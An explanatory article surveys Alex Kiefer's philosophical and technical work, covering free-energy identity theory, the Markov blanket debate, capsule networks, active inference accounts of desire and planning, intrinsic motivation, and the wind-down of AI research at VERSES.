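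Even a perfect match between the two quantities would not prove that they are the same thing, so Kiefer turned to mind–brain identity theory. J. J. C. Smart had argued that if mental states and brain states reliably occur together, the simplest view is that they are the same states. David Lewis made the argument stricter by defining mental states by their causal roles. If pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing, and neuroscientists find a brain state with that role, then that brain state is pain. Kiefer replaced Lewis's everyday truisms about the mind with the equations of variational inference, and neuroscience with physics. His earlier work with Hohwy helps here, because if functional role determines content, the same method can identify a state as specific as seeing red.

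The thesis would apply well beyond brains. Kiefer admitted that if this kind of inference is enough for having a mind, the thesis comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere or nearly so. But it might exclude ordinary computer simulations, because a digital computer typically uses as much energy to store 0.1 as to store 0.9, whereas in the neural code the energy varies with the probability. Kiefer suggested that the thesis could therefore rule out current software and corporations, though not single-celled prokaryotes or galaxies. Anyone who finds it absurd that a galaxy could have a mind has a reason to reject the thesis or to hold that a mind requires more than inference.

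Kiefer named the neural code as the key test. Strong evidence that neurons do not encode probabilities this way would count against the thesis, so the thesis and the free energy principle are falsifiable together, even if the principle alone is not. He compared the two free energies to inertial and gravitational mass, which physicists had shown by experiment to be equal long before they had a theory to explain it, but his paper contains no measurements of the two free energies in a brain.

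In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* and the accompanying replies to critics, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) noted that Friston's recent work distinguishes the free energy in the free energy principle from thermodynamic free energy. Kiefer accepted that the concepts differ but argued that they refer to the same thing in living systems, so the distinction does not refute him. It does mean that he cannot rely on the principle's standard mathematics to establish that identity.

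### The dispute over Markov blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues mainly targeted a different piece of mathematics, the Markov blanket. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes everything else irrelevant to it. In their example, a cat or a burglar can cause movement in a house, movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and a neighbor phones after hearing the alarm. The blanket of "movement" consists of the cat, the burglar, the alarm and the surge. Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about movement from the phone call. The surge is included because it is another possible cause of the alarm.

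The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with statistical models. Friston and others later used it to mark the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, with the senses and the means of action as the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues called the two uses "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets" and argued that researchers had conflated them, treating a feature of a model as a boundary in the world. They listed Kiefer's 2020 paper among the attempts to settle questions about mind and matter this way, although Markov blankets play only a small part in its argument.

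The knee-jerk reflex shows the problem. A doctor's hammer and the patient's own motor command can both activate the same neurons in the spine. If the motor command is the internal state, the hammer becomes part of the patient's blanket because it is another cause of the same effect, like the power surge. In a more detailed model of the leg, the blanket would be somewhere else. Bruineberg and colleagues concluded that locating an organism's boundary mathematically requires further assumptions about how the model maps onto reality.

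Kiefer and Hohwy answered in *Bayesian realism and structural representation* (2022) by applying their theory of the brain to science. They argued that a good theory, like a good internal model, represents the world through its structure, so attributing that structure to the world is not a category mistake. It does not matter whether the model is made of equations or bits of pasta. They added that confidence in a theory should come in degrees and depend on its predictions and prior plausibility, so we don't need to choose sharply between calling it real and calling it a useful tool.

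Bruineberg and colleagues had compared blankets to the contour lines on a map, which nobody expects to find on a hillside. Kiefer and Hohwy replied that hikers do expect to find the slopes those lines represent. They answered the argument that the choice of model depends on the scientist's data and interests by saying that the world contains many sets of dependencies, and that choosing to study one does not make it unreal. They also denied that modeling an organism's beliefs and modeling its boundary are fundamentally different projects, arguing that both aim at real features of the organism.

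In *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) responded to all 35 commentaries together. They classed Kiefer and Hohwy as steadfast realists, along with Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, who had argued that a blanket can represent a real boundary without the organism literally having a Markov blanket. They replied to realists in general that even moderate realism needs a stable, non-arbitrary mapping from the model to the system. They said researchers had so far applied the method only to toy models that assume such a mapping.

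Kiefer and Hohwy's reply shows that a blanket could correspond to something real, but it does not supply that mapping. If every system has many blankets, something else has to determine which one marks the organism's edge, and they largely conceded this. In their view, the principle is interesting for its account of how organisms maintain their boundaries, and people can already tell organisms from their environments without it. This position is more modest than the one Bruineberg and colleagues had attacked, and easier to defend.

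They also conceded that realism about blankets depends on how well such descriptions fit living things, and memory poses a problem for that fit. Someone who heard a cat in the garden an hour ago may still know it is there, even if nothing reaching their senses now indicates it. Their brain carries information about the outside world that is missing from the blanket's present state, which a strict Friston blanket does not allow. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl raised this difficulty in another commentary, and Bruineberg and colleagues took it to mean that the most interesting uses of the principle don't involve Friston blankets.

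## What did Kiefer work on at VERSES, and with whom?

At VERSES, Kiefer worked with Friston and others on how machines could recognize objects, plan ahead and share what they know. Most of the papers have several authors. Kiefer is listed first on a paper about image recognition, third on the lab's white paper on the future of AI, and fifth on a study of planning. Kiefer wrote a 2025 paper on motivation without co-authors.

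VERSES (2026) described its main product, Genius, as a platform for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty. Friston was the company's chief science officer. The company and the Spatial Web Foundation funded the VERSES Research Lab, which worked on physics and biology as well as AI. Maxwell Ramstead, who also had a post at University College London, co-wrote at least five of Kiefer's papers from 2022 and 2023 and was the contact for the white paper. Christopher Buckley of the University of Sussex co-wrote three, including the one on image recognition. He is listed last on that paper, a position that often goes to the senior researcher.

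### Capsule networks

Kiefer, Beren Millidge, who also worked at Oxford, and Alexander Tschantz contributed equally to *Capsule Networks as Generative Models*. Capsule networks analyze an image as a hierarchy of wholes and parts. Each capsule is a group of units whose activity forms a vector. In the version they tested, a long vector means that a certain object or part is present, and the vector's direction describes its position and orientation. The higher layers of a standard image network lose some of this information because their activity stays much the same when an object moves or turns.

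The network has to work out which parts belong to which wholes. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed a method for this in 2017, called routing by agreement. Suppose a photograph shows two faces, with a capsule for each. A capsule that has detected a mouth predicts the pose that each face would have if the mouth belonged to it. At first it sends half of its output to each face. The network then takes the dot product of each prediction with the pose that the face capsule has reached from all its inputs, and adds the result to a running score. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

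share for face A = e^(score A) / (e^(score A) + e^(score B))

If the dot product is 0.8 for face A and 0 for face B every time, face A's share is 0.50 in the first round, 0.69 in the second and 0.83 in the third.

Kiefer and colleagues argued that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference under the assumption that each part belongs to only one whole, as a mouth usually belongs to only one face. The right answer is therefore sparse, meaning that most possible links between parts and wholes are at or near zero. If the purpose of routing is to produce sparse answers, other methods of sparse inference should be able to replace it.

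They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using Sabour's design, which has ten capsules in its top layer, one for each digit. The trained network classified 99.23 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly with three rounds of routing and 99.34 per cent with none, a difference of 11 images. Without an extra network that redrew each image during training, the figures were 99.32 per cent with routing and 99.29 per cent without, a difference of 3 images in the other direction. Routing made no clear difference to accuracy, although the network learned more slowly at first without it.

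The top layer was also sparse, with or without routing. Kiefer and colleagues attributed this to the training signal, which favors a long vector for the correct digit and short vectors for the other nine. When they added another capsule layer in the middle of the network, that layer's activity was not sparse, though the network performed about as well.

They then replaced routing with 500 steps of iterative inference, in which the network adjusts its activity to reduce prediction errors. The top layer became sparse only when they added an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the length of each capsule's vector. This penalty pushes weak activity towards zero as hard as it pushes strong activity, so weak activity tends to disappear. The push from a penalty on the squared length weakens as the activity shrinks. In a toy network with three possible wholes, the L1 penalty left one of them active,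 while the squared penalty spread the activity almost evenly.

The network had the correct label throughout these 500 steps, so the test is no evidence that the method can recognize digits. It is also unsurprising that a penalty favoring sparse activity produced sparse activity. Kiefer and colleagues called their findings "largely negative" but thought the findings still supported the view that routing exists to make activity sparse. The findings fit that view and the simpler conclusion that this network does not need routing equally well.

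The rest of the paper is theoretical. A generative model for capsules has to run from wholes to parts, as a graphics program does when it draws a face and then its features. Kiefer and colleagues built one from self-attention, the operation that transformers use to blend vectors according to how similar they are. Simply replacing routing with attention gives the wrong structure, because each whole ends up with a single part. They therefore reversed the direction, so that each whole predicts a part's vector. The part's new vector is a blend of these predictions, weighted by how well each one matches the part's current vector.

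For example, suppose the mouth's current vector is (1, 0.5), face A predicts (2, 0) and face B predicts (0, 2). The dot products are 2 and 1, so face A's prediction gets a weight of 0.73 and the new vector is about (1.46, 0.54). The new vector is closer to face A's prediction, so repeating the operation raises the weight to 0.86 and then 0.95, which ties the mouth to one face.

In the full model, each whole's prediction is the center of a bell curve, and the weights come from a similar distribution over directions. The same mathematics describes attention in transformers, and the team suggested that it might improve transformers, for instance by letting a network learn how strongly to favor the best match. They left running the model in reverse, from an image back to the objects in it, to future work, so the model is a proposal about what routing approximates and can't yet replace it.

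### Does active inference leave room for desire?

In active inference, an agent acts to make its predictions come true, and some philosophers doubt that this can account for desire. Beliefs and desires normally differ in what has to change when they don't match the world. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none should give up the belief, but someone who wants milk should go and buy some. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) is one statement of the worry that a single predictive model cannot serve as both belief and desire.

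In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) replied that the mathematics does describe desires, although no term in it has that name. They distinguished models of motor control from models of decisions. A person raising an arm does not need a desire for each muscle movement, so a model of motor control can do without desires. A model of decisions includes prior preferences over outcomes. The preferred outcome is the object of desire, and the strength of the preference is the strength of the desire.

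If an agent's preferences give light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1, the strength of its preference for light is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be only about 0.4. These probabilities need not be forecasts, since an agent in a room with no lamp can predict darkness with near certainty and still strongly prefer light.

Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that leaves a dark room either because it prefers something outside or because leaving would give it information. The dark room is an old puzzle for Friston's theory, because a creature that only avoided surprise could apparently stay there forever. Smith and colleagues argued that active inference separates these motives more clearly than the everyday word "desire" does, and that it could also give more precise predictions of what people will do.

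This is a good answer to the charge that the theory has nothing that works like a desire, but it may not leave the theory as simple as its supporters hoped. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that predictive processing with separate beliefs and desires resembles other theories, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward. If they are right, its defenders have to choose between a simple theory and a complete one. In the 2025 paper on motivation, Kiefer wrote that a separate set of preferences is not a deep feature of active inference, because in one formulation the same model supplies both predictions and preferences. That keeps the theory simple but brings back the original charge. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argued that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary.

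### A network of people and machines

The white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, has twenty authors, including Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, the founders of VERSES, which funded the work. Friston and colleagues argued that superintelligence would probably come from many people and machines sharing beliefs over a network, not from a single, ever larger model. The paper was also a business plan, since the first step they proposed was a communication standard of the kind that the Spatial Web Working Group, an engineering group, was already drafting.

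In their main example, someone in a dark room feels a tail, some legs and eventually a trunk, and concludes that an elephant is in the room. Six people can reach this conclusion faster by telling each other what they feel, provided they all know what a trunk is. Suppose an elephant and some other animal are equally likely at first, and three people's reports favor the elephant by 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the reports are independent, the group can multiply these odds to get 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96, compared with at most 0.8 for any of the three alone.

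Machines in this network would send each other probabilities, labeled with what each message is about and where it comes from. The source label matters a great deal because, if all three people were repeating what one of them had felt, multiplying their reports would make the group far too confident. Friston and colleagues noted a related danger, that agents with preferences about whom they interact with can form echo chambers. They also doubted that English could serve as the common language without changes, because programs that learned to write prompts for language models of 2022 and earlier often produced nonsense strings.

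Friston and colleagues described AI alignment as the problem of matching human values with those of hypothetical conscious AI agents. They treated it as part of the broader topic of "sympathetic intelligence", the ability to share parts of another agent's model and see things from its perspective. They hoped to avoid networks in which everyone thinks alike and networks in which agents prey on each other. They argued that there was a technical reason for their proposed network to protect people's individuality, because each person knows something that nobody else does. They also expected that checking the network for bias would be easier, because an auditor could query an agent's explicit model and trace its inferences.

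The weak point is that an agent can understand people very well without caring about them, as con artists do. The white paper describes no mechanism that would make a capable agent use its understanding for people's benefit, and reports no experiment on the question. Friston and colleagues did acknowledge that biased data would produce biased systems whatever the design, and that technical solutions would not be enough without regulation and new social policies. The paper has too many authors to tell which of these views came from Kiefer.

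The paper ends with a timetable. In the January 2024 version, Friston and colleagues allowed six months for agents that plan both to gain information and to get what they prefer. They allowed one year for agents that consider what they will believe after acting, and equated this stage with artificial general intelligence. They allowed two years for agents that can take a user's perspective and eight for the shared superintelligence. VERSES announced the end of its AI research less than two and a half years after that version.

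### Planning backwards from a goal

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (December 2023) follows up an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play a simple version of Pong. The neurons got no reward for hitting the ball, but the experimenters could give them unpredictable noise when they missed. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, who had worked on that experiment, was one of the paper's thirteen authors.

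Friston and colleagues distinguished three kinds of behavior. A thermostat's behavior is merely reactive. Behavior is "sentient", in a special sense that does not require consciousness, if it depends on predictions about what the agent will sense after acting, as an insect's behavior might. Behavior is intentional if the agent plans to reach a particular end state, which may be many steps away. They accepted that by this definition a baby cannot act intentionally, because it lacks a precise enough model of the hidden states of the world. Most people would say a baby reaching for a toy is acting intentionally, so the definition is much narrower than the ordinary one.

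They produced intentional behavior by having the agent work backwards from its goal. Suppose an agent is in a hall and its goal is the garden gate. The hall leads to the kitchen and the cellar, the kitchen leads to the garden, and the garden leads to the gate. Counting back from the gate, the garden is one move away, the kitchen two and the hall three. The agent's next room must be two moves from the gate, so it rules out the cellar and goes to the kitchen without having to compare complete routes.

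In the Pong simulation, an agent without a goal began to hit the ball after about 150 steps and reached rallies of up to seven returns. It had learned that misses led to unpredictable input, and it acted to avoid missing. On a wider court with less height, it managed at most four returns. On that same court, an agent given the goal of hitting the ball reached rallies of four to six returns after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes. The real neurons had never played that well, so the researchers suggested that the neurons' behavior was sentient but not intentional.

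The agent's other preferences still affected how it pursued a goal. In a maze, an agent with a weak preference for staying off forbidden squares crossed one to reach its target. With a strong preference, it took a permitted route of about 20 steps.

The agents' results differed most on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between three towers to match a target arrangement. Both agents looked only one move ahead and had 12 moves to solve each of 100 problems. The agent that worked backwards from the target solved all 100, while the other failed every problem that needed five or more moves.

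This result is modest because the puzzle had only 360 arrangements and the agent already knew every permitted move. Working backwards with that knowledge is bound to find a solution if one exists. Friston and colleagues acknowledged that the method needs precise goals and precise knowledge of what actions do. They also claimed that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behavior, but their simulations compared two active inference agents and did not include a reinforcement learner.

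### What moves an agent to act

Kiefer's solo paper, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), is the best evidence of his own views from this period. In it, he discussed agents whose motivation comes from their own makeup rather than outside rewards. He compared active inference with two other theories and argued that in all three, agents seek as much variety as certain constraints allow.

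One of the other theories is based on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. It is the highest value that the following quantity can take when the agent is free to choose how often it performs each action:

I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome given action)

H stands for entropy, a measure of variety or uncertainty. Imagine a machine with two buttons. If one turns on a light and the other plays a sound, the agent's empowerment is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If both turn on the light, the agent's empowerment is zero. It is also zero if each button produces light or sound at random, because the outcomes vary but the agent does not control them.

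Kiefer argued that an active inference agent is empowered in this sense, but that its preferences also constrain it. His derivation equates the quantity above with the entropy of the agent's policy, or plan of action, minus the entropy of the outcome given the policy, but the two are not equal in general. If an agent presses the two buttons equally often and both turn on the light, his formula gives 0.69 when the correct answer is zero. He should have subtracted the uncertainty about the policy that remains once the outcome is known. The corrected formula still favors variety in action, so his general comparison still holds.

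The other theory, the maximum occupancy principle, reverses the usual view by treating reward as a means to exploration. An agent seeks food and safety so that it can keep doing many different things, and it avoids death because a dead agent has no options left. Kiefer objected that this works only because the simulations treat death as a state in which nothing ever changes. When a real organism dies, its boundary with its surroundings breaks down and the entropy of the whole system rises. An agent that sought only entropy should therefore find death attractive, unless the model already separates the agent from its environment, which Kiefer counted as a hidden constraint.

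A supporter of the principle could reply that it concerns variety in the agent's own actions, which death does end. But this reply assumes an agent with a set of actions, which is the constraint Kiefer had in mind. His objection is persuasive as a point about what the theory assumes, but it gives no reason to expect the simulated agents to behave differently.

Kiefer concluded that exploration is at least as basic to agency as the pursuit of rewards. Borrowing from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, he described intrinsic motivation as a "will to live" that takes different forms in different agents. He ran no experiments, and he set aside published comparisons in which agents following the maximum occupancy principle explored more than other agents. He did so partly because those agents could see the full state of their environment, so the part of active inference that deals with ambiguity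 had no effect.

Kiefer also worked on consciousness at VERSES. He was third author, with Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, of *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023), which applies the free energy principle to conscious experience. A patent followed in August 2025.

### The end of AI research at VERSES

By late 2025 the company was short of money. In November, VERSES arranged to raise 14 million Canadian dollars from investors and began to cut staff. On 16 January 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it would reduce its headcount by about half, partly by dismissing some people it had already furloughed. René and Mapes resigned in February, for what VERSES (2026) called personal reasons, and David Scott became interim chief executive. VERSES reported that Scott planned to turn the company's research into products, starting with financial services.

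The plan did not work, and on 18 June 2026 VERSES announced that it intended to stop AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. It cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue. Scott said the company had tried to raise funds, merge or sell assets but could not close a deal. Friston resigned as chief science officer. The president and the chief technology officer also resigned, after disagreements with the board over issues that included unpaid wages. The announcement is mostly about money, so it is weak evidence against active inference as an approach to AI, although the company had evidently not turned the research into a product that could support the business.

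Kiefer's February 2025 paper lists both VERSES and Monash as affiliations, but the October 2025 preprint on embodiment does not list VERSES. Affiliations on papers can lag behind job changes, so we can't tell from these dates when Kiefer left the company. Kiefer's current post is also unclear.
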